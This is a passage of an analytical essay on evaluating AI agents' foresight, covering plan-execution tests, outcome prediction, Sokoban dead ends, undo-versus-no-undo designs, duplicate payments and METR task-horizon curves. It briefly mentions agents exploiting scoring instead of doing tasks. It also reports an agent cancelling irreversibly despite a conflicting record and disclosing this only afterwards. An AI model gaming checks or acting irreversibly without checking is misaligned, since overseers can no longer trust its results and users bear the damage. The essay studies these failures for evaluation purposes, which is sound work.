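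Adding numbers is an unusually easy task to execute, since the order doesn't matter and a model can split the sum into parts. An evaluator can match planning more closely by giving the model a valid plan for the same problem and asking for the resulting state. In PlanBench's version of this test, GPT-4 gave the right final state in 31.8% of cases, slightly less often than it wrote a valid plan itself. If a model can't follow a correct plan to its end, its failure to write one is little evidence about its strategy. A model that writes valid plans but can't state their results has probably learned what plans usually look like.

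### Predicting what an action will do

All of these tests give the agent the rules. A web agent gets no list of preconditions for a checkout button, so it has to know or infer what the button does. A prediction test directly measures whether it can. The agent writes down what it expects to observe after an action, the evaluator runs the action, and a program or a judge compares the prediction with the result.

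Psychologists have long used this kind of knowledge to tell foresight from habit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Edward Tolman's finding that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. Researchers disagree about whether language models have comparable internal models of the world, and Yann LeCun has argued that models that generate text one token at a time lack them in principle. A prediction test can show whether a language model's predictions are correct, but not whether they come from an internal model.

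The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses the term "language world model" for a language model that predicts the next observation from the history and the current action. Its benchmark covers seven domains, including terminals, websites and phones. Examples include predicting the screen that appears after an agent taps "Buy Now" and predicting the error message from a script that runs out of memory.

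*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested predictions in two text-based environments, the household tasks of ALFWorld and the simulated science laboratory of ScienceWorld. On its own, Gemma-4-31B predicted the exact next observation in 2.7% of ALFWorld steps and 7.6% of ScienceWorld steps. These figures were low largely because an exact match requires identical wording. When the model could consult a memory of what earlier actions had done, the figures rose to 56% and 62%.

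That memory consists of real actions and their results, so an evaluator measuring one-shot competence shouldn't attribute the whole improvement to foresight. In a control experiment with the smaller Gemma-4-26B, clearing the memory before each run reduced exact matches from 53% to 44% in the household and from 52% to 21% in the laboratory.

Two of the errors are especially relevant to planning. In the household, the model predicted that "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1" would pick up the bottle, but the environment returned "Nothing happens." In the laboratory, it predicted that a command to connect a light bulb to a switch would work, but the simulator didn't recognise the command. Both times, the memory had supplied examples of similar actions that succeeded. An agent that sees the result of each action will notice such a failure and try something else, but in an open-loop plan, every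 later step that needs the bottle fails too.

An average score can hide this kind of error. If 90% of the actions in a test set succeed, a model that always predicts success is right 90% of the time but never predicts a failure. Evaluators should therefore report separately how many of the failing actions the agent predicted would fail. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the output of machine-learning programs before running them, keeps failed runs in its training data for a similar reason. A predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs, which are the most important to catch.

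Models also tend to include too many possibilities when they write out the rules of an entire environment. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), language models turned descriptions of games into programs. Of the 134 programs that passed the basic validity checks, only 28 matched the reference exactly. Among the other 107, by the paper's count, 55 had extra states and 52 had extra transitions, meaning moves from one state to another that the reference doesn't contain. A plan that relies on such a move will look valid but fail when someone tries it.

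### Good predictions, bad use of them

Accurate predictions help only if the agent uses them well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator that was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were exact. Agents could try out actions there before taking them. The tasks included Sokoban, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. Most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Across these tasks and a set of visual questions, some agents used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions they got.

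The models were of the GPT-5 generation or older, so current agents may do better. But the design is good because a perfect simulator rules out poor knowledge of the environment as the cause of an agent's failure. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) provides similar evidence from small text-based grid worlds, where agents sometimes had the information they needed but seemed to fail at turning it into action.

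Zhang and colleagues found that better predictions didn't reliably lead to more completed tasks. With GPT-5.4 mini, adding their predictor raised success in two of four settings and lowered it in the other two, all within the margin of error. One reason is that their main measure was success within five trials of up to 30 steps each, which gave agents many chances to recover from wrong predictions. Foresight should help more when there is only one trial, but Gemma-4-26B's first-trial results were also mixed. They rose from 28.9% to 36.7% for one type of agent in the laboratory but fell from 22.4% to 19.4% for the same type in the household.

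Searching through predictions can also make an agent overconfident. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) used Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. Agents planned with a language model that simulated the game, and the researchers replayed the plans in the real game engine. When the other players' moves were unknown, the plans did better in the simulation than in the real engine. Considering more candidate moves increased the predicted gain but not the actual gain.

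We should expect this on statistical grounds. Suppose ten moves are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The move with the highest estimate will seem 7.7 points better than it is, on average, because it is the one with the largest error in its favor. An evaluator should therefore compare the predicted and actual results of the actions the agent chose, since measuring accuracy over all the candidates would miss this bias.

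Evaluators can collect such comparisons during ordinary runs by asking the agent for a prediction before each action. *WMLLM* (2026) uses a similar method in training, where the agent must predict the consequences of its candidate solution and the size of its error becomes part of the training signal. Writing predictions may make the agent more careful than usual, so evaluators also need control runs without them.

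### When the agent needs to look first

When important facts are unknown, a good planner finds them out, as a doctor does by ordering a blood test before choosing a drug. An evaluation that forbids this will underestimate the planner's foresight. The PDDL problems avoid this difficulty because they describe the starting state completely, which real tasks rarely do.

*GAVEL* (2026), a planning system for household robots, starts from guesses about where objects are, writes a full action sequence for each task in a single query, and checks the sequence against a symbolic model of the house. The check can catch an attempt to take a cup from a closed cupboard. But if the cup isn't in the cupboard the system guessed, the plan passes the check and then fails when the robot carries it out.

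Evaluators can solve this by asking for a conditional plan, which specifies what to do after each possible observation. The agent in the earlier example had to raise a price from €12 to €15 in a shop's database, but it couldn't know in advance whether the database stored euros or cents. Its conditional plan could be: "Read the old price. If it is 12, write 15. If it is 1200, write 1500. If it is anything else, stop and ask." The agent still commits to the whole plan before seeing any result, so it can't retry, but it gets credit for knowing what to check.

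A program can check this plan by running it on three copies of the database, one with prices in euros, one in cents and one with an unexpected value. If the first two are equally likely, a fixed instruction to write 15 succeeds in half of those cases, and the conditional plan succeeds in all of them. Sometimes a planner doesn't need the observation. Raising the stored number by 25% gives the right price in either unit, though it would store the wrong price if the old one weren't €12.

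A conditional plan with ten yes-or-no observations can have 1,024 branches, so the agent needs general rules, such as "open the cupboards one by one until you find the cup." None of the plan tests above requires such rules. The closest is a part of PlanBench with problems that a single program with loops and conditions can solve. The model is given an example of the program's output and writes the plan for a new problem. GPT-4 succeeded in 28.2% of cases. But the model's answer is still a fixed list of actions, so the test shows only whether it picked up the pattern.

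Conditional plans suit tasks such as a database change, a laboratory protocol or a software release, where an evaluator can list the important unknowns. On a live website, the agent may see any of thousands of pages, and no plan can cover them all, so the evaluator has to let the agent observe as it goes and can take away only its chance to repair mistakes.

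## Testing action where mistakes cannot be undone

An evaluator can test an agent's foresight without asking for the whole plan in advance by letting it see the result of every action but giving it no way to repair mistakes.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked goals but can't pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. *PACE* (2026) points out that mistakes in a sliding-tile puzzle are reversible. In the small Sokoban level below, @ is the player, $ is the box, # is a wall and the dot is the goal.

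```
Before the push      After the push

#######              #######
#    .#              #    .#
#@$ # #              # @$# #
#  ## #              #  ## #
#######              #######
```

The player is already in position to push the box right, and doing so brings it one square closer to the goal. But the box now has a wall on its right and another below it. To move it out again, the player would have to stand inside one of those walls, so the level is unsolvable. The game gives no sign of this, and the player can keep walking. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) calls such positions trap states. The player could instead have solved the level in eight moves by walking below the box, pushing it up to the top row and then pushing it right three times.

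The score for the same bad push depends on the rules. If the agent can undo the push, it solves the level and passes. If the evaluator also scores efficiency by squaring the ratio of the best action count to the agent's, the push and the undo raise the agent's count from eight to ten and lower its score to (8/10)² = 64%. If the agent can neither undo nor restart, it scores zero.

### Dead ends and single lives

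Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, tested models on 225 Sokoban levels without undo. In the interactive version, the agent makes up to three moves at a time and then sees the new board. A solver program checks the position, and the run ends as soon as the solver proves that the level has become unsolvable. The researchers also had the models write the whole plan in advance, and they ran a maze game with similar graphics but no boxes. These are the success rates when the models saw the board as an image:

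| Model | Sokoban, whole plan in advance | Sokoban, up to three moves at a time | Maze, up to three moves at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 61.8% | 81.3% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.2% | 87.1% | 100.0% |

Seeing the board again raised GPT-6.1's score by 19.5 points and Gemini's by 4.9, although neither could take back a push. GPT-6.1 was worse than Gemini at tracking the player's position over many moves, so an open-loop test underrates how well it chooses moves. The remaining failures came mostly from poor foresight. Across image and text versions of the levels, the two models failed 140 of 900 interactive runs, and 131 of those ended with an irreversible push.

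Both models solved nearly every maze, where a player can always walk back. But a maze without boxes also needs less planning, so this result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from irreversibility. Isolating that effect requires testing the same game with and without the ability to undo mistakes.

Trouble reading the board can also look like poor planning. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 32.4% of the Sokoban levels interactively when it received the board as text, but only 5.8% when it received images. When Zhang and colleagues trained this model on the solver's solutions, its success rate with text fell to 18.7%, and the number of runs ending in a dead end rose from 135 to 159. The trained model made more moves per turn, so it seems to have learned to commit to moves faster without learning which pushes were safe.

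Longer games raise the same problem when the agent has one life and no saved positions. *TextQuests* (2025) tested language models on text-based video games with and without an automatic save after every command. The saves let an agent that reaches an unwinnable position go back to any earlier step. After 500 steps, they improved the results of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.0 by more than 10% and those of the weaker Grok 3 Mini by 6%, so the stronger models benefited more. *PuzzleJAX* (2025) partly attributes the poor play of language models in its puzzle games to the lack of undo and restart, but its agents also had no memory of their earlier actions, which probably contributed.

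In a true one-life test, the agent also can't carry notes from one run of a game into the next.

### Charging for every action

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small games without instructions, lets agents repair mistakes, but the extra actions lower their score. It scores each completed level by squaring the ratio of human to agent actions. The benchmark's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a cap on the credit for agents that are much more efficient than people. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that a restart also counts as an action and only returns the agent to the start of the current level.

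Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the last one counts five times as much as the first. The first level is easy enough that a random player may complete it by chance. On the official leaderboard, a run stops once the agent has used five times as many actions as the human baseline. An agent that finished a level at this limit would score (1/5)² = 4% on it.

Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. An agent that beats the baseline has therefore used fewer actions than a typical successful player.

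When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models scored much lower, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

The most detailed comparison with people, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, concerns an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might solve the games but need many more actions than people. Brute-force methods still need many more, but blind trial and error can't explain how a model finishes in about half the actions of a successful human player.

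The scaffold made a large difference to the score. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% in the standard scaffold, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 98.6% in a scaffold that also preserves its earlier reasoning. The games and their reset rules were the same in both, so the 36-point gain came from better memory management. The comparison with people comes from the second scaffold. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also depended on a scaffold that preserves earlier reasoning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open-weight system that records confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files. Running on a single graphics card, it scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition.

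The very low scores at launch may also have depended less on planning than they appeared to. *DiG-bench* (2026) turned five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% at launch, cleared every level, and humans no longer had an advantage in the number of actions. The public games are easier than the private ones used for the official score, and the text versions could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly. Still, much of the original difficulty probably came from reading the grids.

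Action counts are a good measure of how much experience an agent needs in a new environment, but they are less useful for predicting what it will do when a mistake is final. An agent can lose a level, restart it and still beat the human count, because people also use actions to learn how a game works. An evaluator could use the replays to calculate a stricter figure, the share of levels an agent completes without losing, undoing or restarting. This figure might still separate the models at the top of the leaderboard, where scores are now close to 100%.

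### The same tasks with and without undo

An evaluator can measure how much an agent depends on retries by giving it the same tasks twice, once with undo and once without, while keeping the starting states, model, scaffold and budget the same. The drop in success rate without undo measures that dependence, at least on those tasks.

Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks under both rules. Each solves 90 with undo. Without undo, agent A solves 85 and agent B solves 40. Task by task, the results might look like this:

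| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved under both rules | 82 | 38 |
| Solved only with undo | 8 | 52 |
| Solved only without undo | 3 | 2 |
| Never solved | 7 | 8 |

An ordinary evaluation with undo would rate the agents as equal. For real work without undo, A is more than twice as good.

Let n be the number of tasks, b the number an agent solves only with undo and c the number it solves only without. The drop is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

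√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error of agent A's drop is √(11 − 0.25)/100, or 3.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for A's drop of 5 points runs from −1 to 11. For B's drop of 50 points, it runs from 39 to 61. B clearly depends on undo, while A might lose as much as 11 points without it or nothing at all. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated A's two scores as separate samples, A's interval would widen to between −4 and 14 points. The evaluator would need about 340 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 5 points, assuming the results split in the same proportions.

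The few tasks that an agent solves only without undo mostly reflect chance variation between runs. Running the undo condition twice measures this variation. If the agent solves eight tasks in one run but not the other under identical rules, a similar number of mismatches between the conditions with and without undo is little evidence that undo made a difference.

The drop is also hard to interpret for weak agents, because an agent that solves only 10% of tasks with undo can't lose more than 10 percentage points. The evaluator should therefore also report the share of tasks solved with undo that the agent still solves without it. That share is 91% for A (82 of 90 tasks) and 42% for B (38 of 90).

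Undo should restore the environment but leave the agent's memory unchanged, because an agent that forgot the failed action would probably choose it again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes this distinction between what an agent knows and what it has changed in the world. The paper also counts an action as irreversible if undoing it would be prohibitively expensive, so the undo condition shouldn't include reversals that no real user would pay for.

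*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this type with eight open-weight models. In each of 500 puzzles, the agent must draw a line through a grid from a start point to an end point without crossing its own path. The line must also satisfy rules such as passing through certain dots or separating colours. The agent sees the grid and the legal moves at every step, and it can take back moves in only one of the two conditions.

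Allowing agents to undo moves helped them reach the end point. Without undo, R1 Distill Qwen 32B reached it in 50% of puzzles and trapped itself in the rest. With undo, it reached the end point in 88%. But reaching the end point more often did not reliably lead to more correct solutions. The share of puzzles solved rose by 1 to 3 points for some of the weaker models, but fell from 16.0% to about 10% for the strongest, GPT-OSS 120B, which is too large a drop on 500 puzzles to be chance.

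One reason may be that agents couldn't undo the most common mistake, finishing a line that broke a rule, under either condition. The run ended as soon as the line reached the end point, and the environment checked the rules only then, so an agent could back out of a dead end but couldn't correct a finished line. GPT-OSS also took back very few moves. Human players scored 98%, but the puzzles were too hard for these models, and a much easier set would better measure how much they depend on undo.

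### A matched control: thin ice

The best example of a control for irreversibility comes from learned control systems rather than language models. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that use a latent world model, a neural network that predicts the result of an action in a compressed form instead of as a full image. The planner tries out sequences of actions in the model, carries out the start of the best one, then looks at the result and plans again.

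Most such planners predict a single future for each plan, which is a problem when an action has two possible outcomes. Suppose a direct route takes 10 units of time but crosses thin ice, and half the time the agent falls through and is stuck until the run ends at 50. The expected time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 units, so a detour that takes 20 is better. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of crossing and falling, which matches neither outcome, so the prediction doesn't show the danger.

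Chowdhury and colleagues compared planners in a room with this kind of trap and in a second room, used as a control, where random pushes move the agent around but nothing is irreversible. The table leaves out two planners that don't use the new way of scoring plans.

| Planner | Room with the trap | Control room |
|---|---|---|
| One predicted future | 77.5% | 100% |
| Several futures, from random variation in the network | 96.5% | 100% |
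| Several futures, from a trained sampler | 98.5% | 100% |
| Several futures, with extra weight on bad outcomes | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Several futures, with plans that can branch | 99.5% | 100% |

The one-future planner's perfect score in the control room rules out the explanation that it was just bad at steering. The two rooms still differ in other ways, since the control room has its own kind of randomness. Four of the tasks have a closer control, in which the hazard is switched off. The one-future planner solved at least 99.5% of the test cases in each of these tasks with the hazard off, and between 57.5% and 77.5% with it on, so the hazard lowered its score by between 22 and 42 points.

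Giving the one-future planner over 20 times as many candidate plans to search raised its success rate by only 10 points in the trap room and hardly at all in the other three tasks. Sampling several futures wasn't enough by itself either. Across the four tasks, a planner that sampled several futures but judged them by their distance from the goal succeeded 61.9% of the time. Distance is a poor measure here because an agent at the bottom of a hole can be very close to the goal. Judging such futures by the expected time to arrive raised the success rate to 88.9%.

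In one of the other tasks, the agent had to push a block around a pit. The full method succeeded 13.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for an older planner that pushed the block straight across. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that their planner fails at the manipulation tasks even without the risk. An evaluator of language agents should expect the same problem and first check that the agent can do the task when mistakes can be undone. If it can't, failing when mistakes are permanent isn't evidence of recklessness.

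### When the retry does the damage

In office software, retrying an action can be the irreversible mistake. Suppose an agent charges a customer €1,200 and the payment goes through, but the confirmation is lost and the agent sees only a timeout. If it sends the request again, the customer pays twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of runs with the same workflow and random seed. In one run of each pair, the service carries out a change but its reply never arrives. A run passes only if every required change happened exactly once. The main study had 2,880 pairs, with two small Llama models on 12 workflows such as wire transfers and database changes. The agents passed 83.5% of the normal runs and 39.0% of the runs with a lost reply. When they passed the normal run of a pair, they also passed the other run 46.7% of the time.

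With a simple rule that repeats a failed request up to three times, 53.3% of runs produced duplicates. A standard remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so the server recognises a repeat and ignores it. With keys, success on subscription renewals rose from 40% to 100%, and on wire transfers from 65% to 100%. Six of the 12 services had no protection against duplicates, and the keys didn't help there. Success over all workflows rose by 10.7 points, with an interval from 0 to 24. The interval is wide despite the thousands of runs because there were only 12 different workflows.

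These results seem to reflect the scaffold and the services at least as much as the models. On five of the unprotected workflows, the simple retry rule produced a duplicate every time, whatever the model. Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between normal and faulty runs with commercial models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. To measure a model's own foresight, the evaluator would have to switch off automatic retries and let the agent look up whether the payment went through, which an agent with foresight would do before paying again.

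### Choosing the rules of the test

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) compared reversible and irreversible versions of an action in cases where the tool's output left out relevant information. In one condition, four of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible, so some agents do take reversibility into account, but far from all. Qwen3.5-27B sometimes went ahead with an irreversible cancellation despite a second matching record. In 63% of those runs, it mentioned the other match in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

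It therefore makes sense to run the tasks without undo in two versions, one in which the instructions give the agent the rule and one in which it has to work the rule out. The first version shows how carefully the agent can act. The difference between the two results shows how often it fails to recognise a permanent action without help. For a single headline score, the agent should get the same information about the system as a new employee would. A warning can also reveal that a task contains a trap, so the same warning should appear in tasks without traps.

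**The number of dead ends.** Suppose a task has several decision points, each with one safe and one fatal option. An agent that chooses at random survives one decision point in 50% of runs, five in 3% and ten in 0.1%. An agent that picks the safe option 95% of the time survives one in 95% of runs, five in 77% and ten in 60%. Luck therefore affects the result too much when a task has only one dead end. Using ten makes luck almost irrelevant, but a score of 60% can make a fairly careful agent look poor unless the evaluator also reports the rate per decision.

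Besides foreseeable dangers, some tasks should contain an action that looks dangerous but is safe and necessary. Otherwise, an agent could do well by avoiding everything that looks dangerous.

A random agent shows how much of a score could be luck. In the Sokoban test by Zhang and colleagues, random moves solved 0.5% of levels. ARC-AGI-3 includes only levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 tries, except for the easy opening levels. Random play has a 1 in 355 chance of solving one of those.

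A purely reactive agent, which takes whichever available action looks best at the moment without looking ahead, is a harder baseline to beat. In the Sokoban level above, it would push the box right, closer to the goal, and lose. But if such an agent solves 40% of a test's levels, those levels don't require much foresight, and the evaluator should report results on the other 60% separately. A slightly more sophisticated program won the ARC-AGI-3 preview competition in 2025 with a score of 12.58%. It had learned to predict which actions would change the screen, but not which ones would lead towards a win.

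An agent that never acts makes no irreversible mistakes but also completes no tasks, so a low error rate can't be the main score. In 38% of the Sokoban image levels, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote plans that never pushed a box. Zhang and colleagues labeled these plans separately from dead ends and from runs that used up their moves. *UndoBench* similarly counts missing changes as well as duplicate ones. For agents that can consult a user, the evaluator should also count questions the agent could have answered from what it had already seen.

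Stopping is sometimes the right decision, though, and an evaluator can reward it without making it the best strategy on every task. One way is to give 1 point for success, 0 for stopping and −c for an irreversible error. An agent with probability p of success scores p − (1 − p)c points on average if it acts, so acting is worthwhile only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). For c = 1, the threshold is 50%. For c = 9, where one error cancels out nine successes, it is 90%. The agent needs to know c before it starts so that it can weigh the risk of acting.

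## How task horizons are measured and converted to higher reliability

An agent may need a success rate of 90% or more before an irreversible action is worth the risk, but the best-known figures on AI agents are for lower rates. METR, a research non-profit, publishes task horizons at 50% and 80%. A task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a fitted curve puts the agent's success rate at the given percentage. A short formula converts the published horizons to a 99% horizon, but the result can change tenfold depending on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm or rule out.

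### From human working time to a curve

METR introduced the method with 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The current version has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

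1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, that is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. Failed attempts don't count.
2. METR puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, and launches six independent runs of every task in the main set. (In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR gives eight as the typical number.) In each run, the agent works over many steps, up to a limit on tokens and time.
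3. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then check for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's results. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. For a task that takes a person time t, it gives

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

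When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the agent succeeds 67% of the time at half its horizon and 33% at twice its horizon. With β = 2, those rates are 80% and 20%. METR estimates h and β separately for each model and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

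The human completion times are rough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid measurements for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate for those. People also start the tasks with little context, as a new employee would, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

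### Retries within runs but not between them

During a run, an agent can execute its code, read the error and try again until it reaches a limit. The people timed for the human baseline generally get the same instructions and tools, so they can debug too. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Most of the work in such a task is correcting mistakes, so an evaluator couldn't forbid corrections without changing the task.

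METR has also observed that agents often write code in one go where people would work in several rounds, which is one reason agents are fast. This is a sign of planning ability, but the task horizon doesn't measure how often they do this.

The human times include retries as well. Suppose two tasks each take a person an hour. The first is all routine typing, and the second is 10 minutes of writing code followed by 50 minutes of looking for a bug. The method treats them as equally long, but an agent with enough foresight to avoid the bug could finish the second with much less work.

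METR averages an agent's results across runs instead of counting only the best run, so a task that the agent solves in three of six runs counts as 50%. The curve therefore describes pass@1, the agent's rate of success in a single run.

### Extending the curve to 99%

Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours might have an 80% horizon one fifth as long, or 3 hours 12 minutes. At 80% reliability, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so (1/4)^(1/β) must equal 1/5. Then 1/β is ln 5 / ln 4, about 1.16, and β is about 0.86.

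At 99% reliability, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, so a 50% horizon of 16 hours (960 minutes) becomes 960 × (1/99)^1.16, or about 4.6 minutes. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person two working days would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than five minutes.

This figure is extremely sensitive to the slope. If the 80% horizon were a tenth of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth, the 99% horizon would be 28 seconds, so halving the 80% horizon divides the 99% horizon by ten. A ratio of one tenth is realistic. The estimates in METR's March note give Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The formula would then give it a 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds.

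METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Even its 80% figure comes from a two-parameter curve fitted to all the tasks at once, not from a separate measurement. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR points out that an agent that gets better at very long tasks can have a lower 80% horizon as a result, because success on those tasks makes the whole curve shallower, so it crosses 80% at a shorter task length.

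### A constant rate of failure

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a simpler curve for the same data. It assumes that the agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. With a half-life of 16 hours, an agent succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks, 25% of 32-hour tasks and 12.5% of 48-hour tasks.

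The formula for this model is

p-horizon = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

With a half-life (the 50% horizon) of 16 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, three times the figure from METR's curve. The model has no slope to estimate, so its 80% horizon is always about a third of its 50% horizon. Here that is 5 hours 9 minutes, well above the 3 hours 12 minutes assumed in the example. An evaluator who had measured the shorter 80% horizon would already have a reason to doubt the 14-minute estimate.

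One rationale for a constant failure rate, given in the version of the essay published by Forethought, is that a task consists of a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt. This describes an agent that gets only one try at each step better than it describes METR's runs, where an agent can recover from most errors. In those runs, the failure rate covers only the mistakes that the agent doesn't repair, so it understates how often the agent makes mistakes.

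Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026. The evidence was a new analysis of METR's data using the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying survival times. It adds a second parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was significantly below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and had changed little over the years. Agents therefore do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than a constant rate with the same 50% horizon would imply.

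The table applies all three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

| Success rate | METR's curve, β = 0.86 | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 3 h 12 min | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 90% | 1 h 15 min | 2 h 26 min | 42 min |
| 99% | 4.6 min | 14 min | 50 s |
| 99.9% | 19 s | 83 s | 1 s |

The columns differ by a factor of about two at 80%, 17 at 99% and nearly 80 at 99.9%. Curves that match at both 50% and 80% can still differ at 99%. A Weibull curve with horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 12 minutes at 80% has k = 0.70 and a 99% horizon of 2.4 minutes, half the 99% horizon on METR's curve.

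The data don't establish whether METR's curve or the Weibull curve is correct. Ord reports that METR's fits slightly better, but slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible before considering the data. In Ord's comparison, the 99% horizon was one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, a bigger gap than in the table. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

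These curves also don't establish that agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on, because none of them uses data on when in a run an agent failed. They compare success rates across tasks of different lengths, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling failure rate by itself.

Suppose an agent's tasks are split equally between unfamiliar work, where its half-life is one hour, and familiar work, where its half-life is 100 hours. Its overall success rate falls by 25% over the first hour of task length but by only 7% between 10 and 20 hours, even though its failure rate on each kind of work is constant, because by then nearly all its successes are on familiar work. Logs provide more direct evidence of when agents fail, and in the failed Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues labelled, the decisive error did typically come early.

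The choice of curve matters much less in the middle of the range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with exponential decay on mathematical programming problems. Both curves produced similar model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study treats METR's curve as a convenient summary of one benchmark, not as an account of how a model's reasoning fails.

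### What a 50% success rate consists of

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks at its horizon could be solving each task on half its attempts, or solving half the tasks on every attempt and the rest never. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

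Extra runs can therefore help only on the last third. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on those tasks, its average success rate over all three groups would be 50%. Even with unlimited runs and a perfect way to pick the best, it would solve only 67% of the tasks. If every one of those runs had to succeed, it would solve only 33%.

These limits are approximate because six runs aren't many. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task fails six times in a row 53% of the time, so some of the "never" tasks may be solvable with more attempts. Likewise, an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task succeeds all six times 53% of the time.

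Nguyen and Fithian found the same consistency across 26 AI systems. If runs of the same task were independent given its length, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all passes or all fails. The actual share was 83%. Some of this gap is expected because two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

METR's curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at minutes at best, but GPT-5 succeeded every time on some two-hour tasks. A user who could recognise those tasks in advance could give it much longer work than the 99% horizon suggests. However, task length alone isn't enough to identify them, and neither is a record of six successes.

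### How few tasks there are

Critics often say that METR has too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post about the original version, counted only six samples between two and four hours for one model, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore have raised a model's horizon considerably by training it on such contests.

METR agreed that it needed more long tasks. When it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in early 2026, it raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

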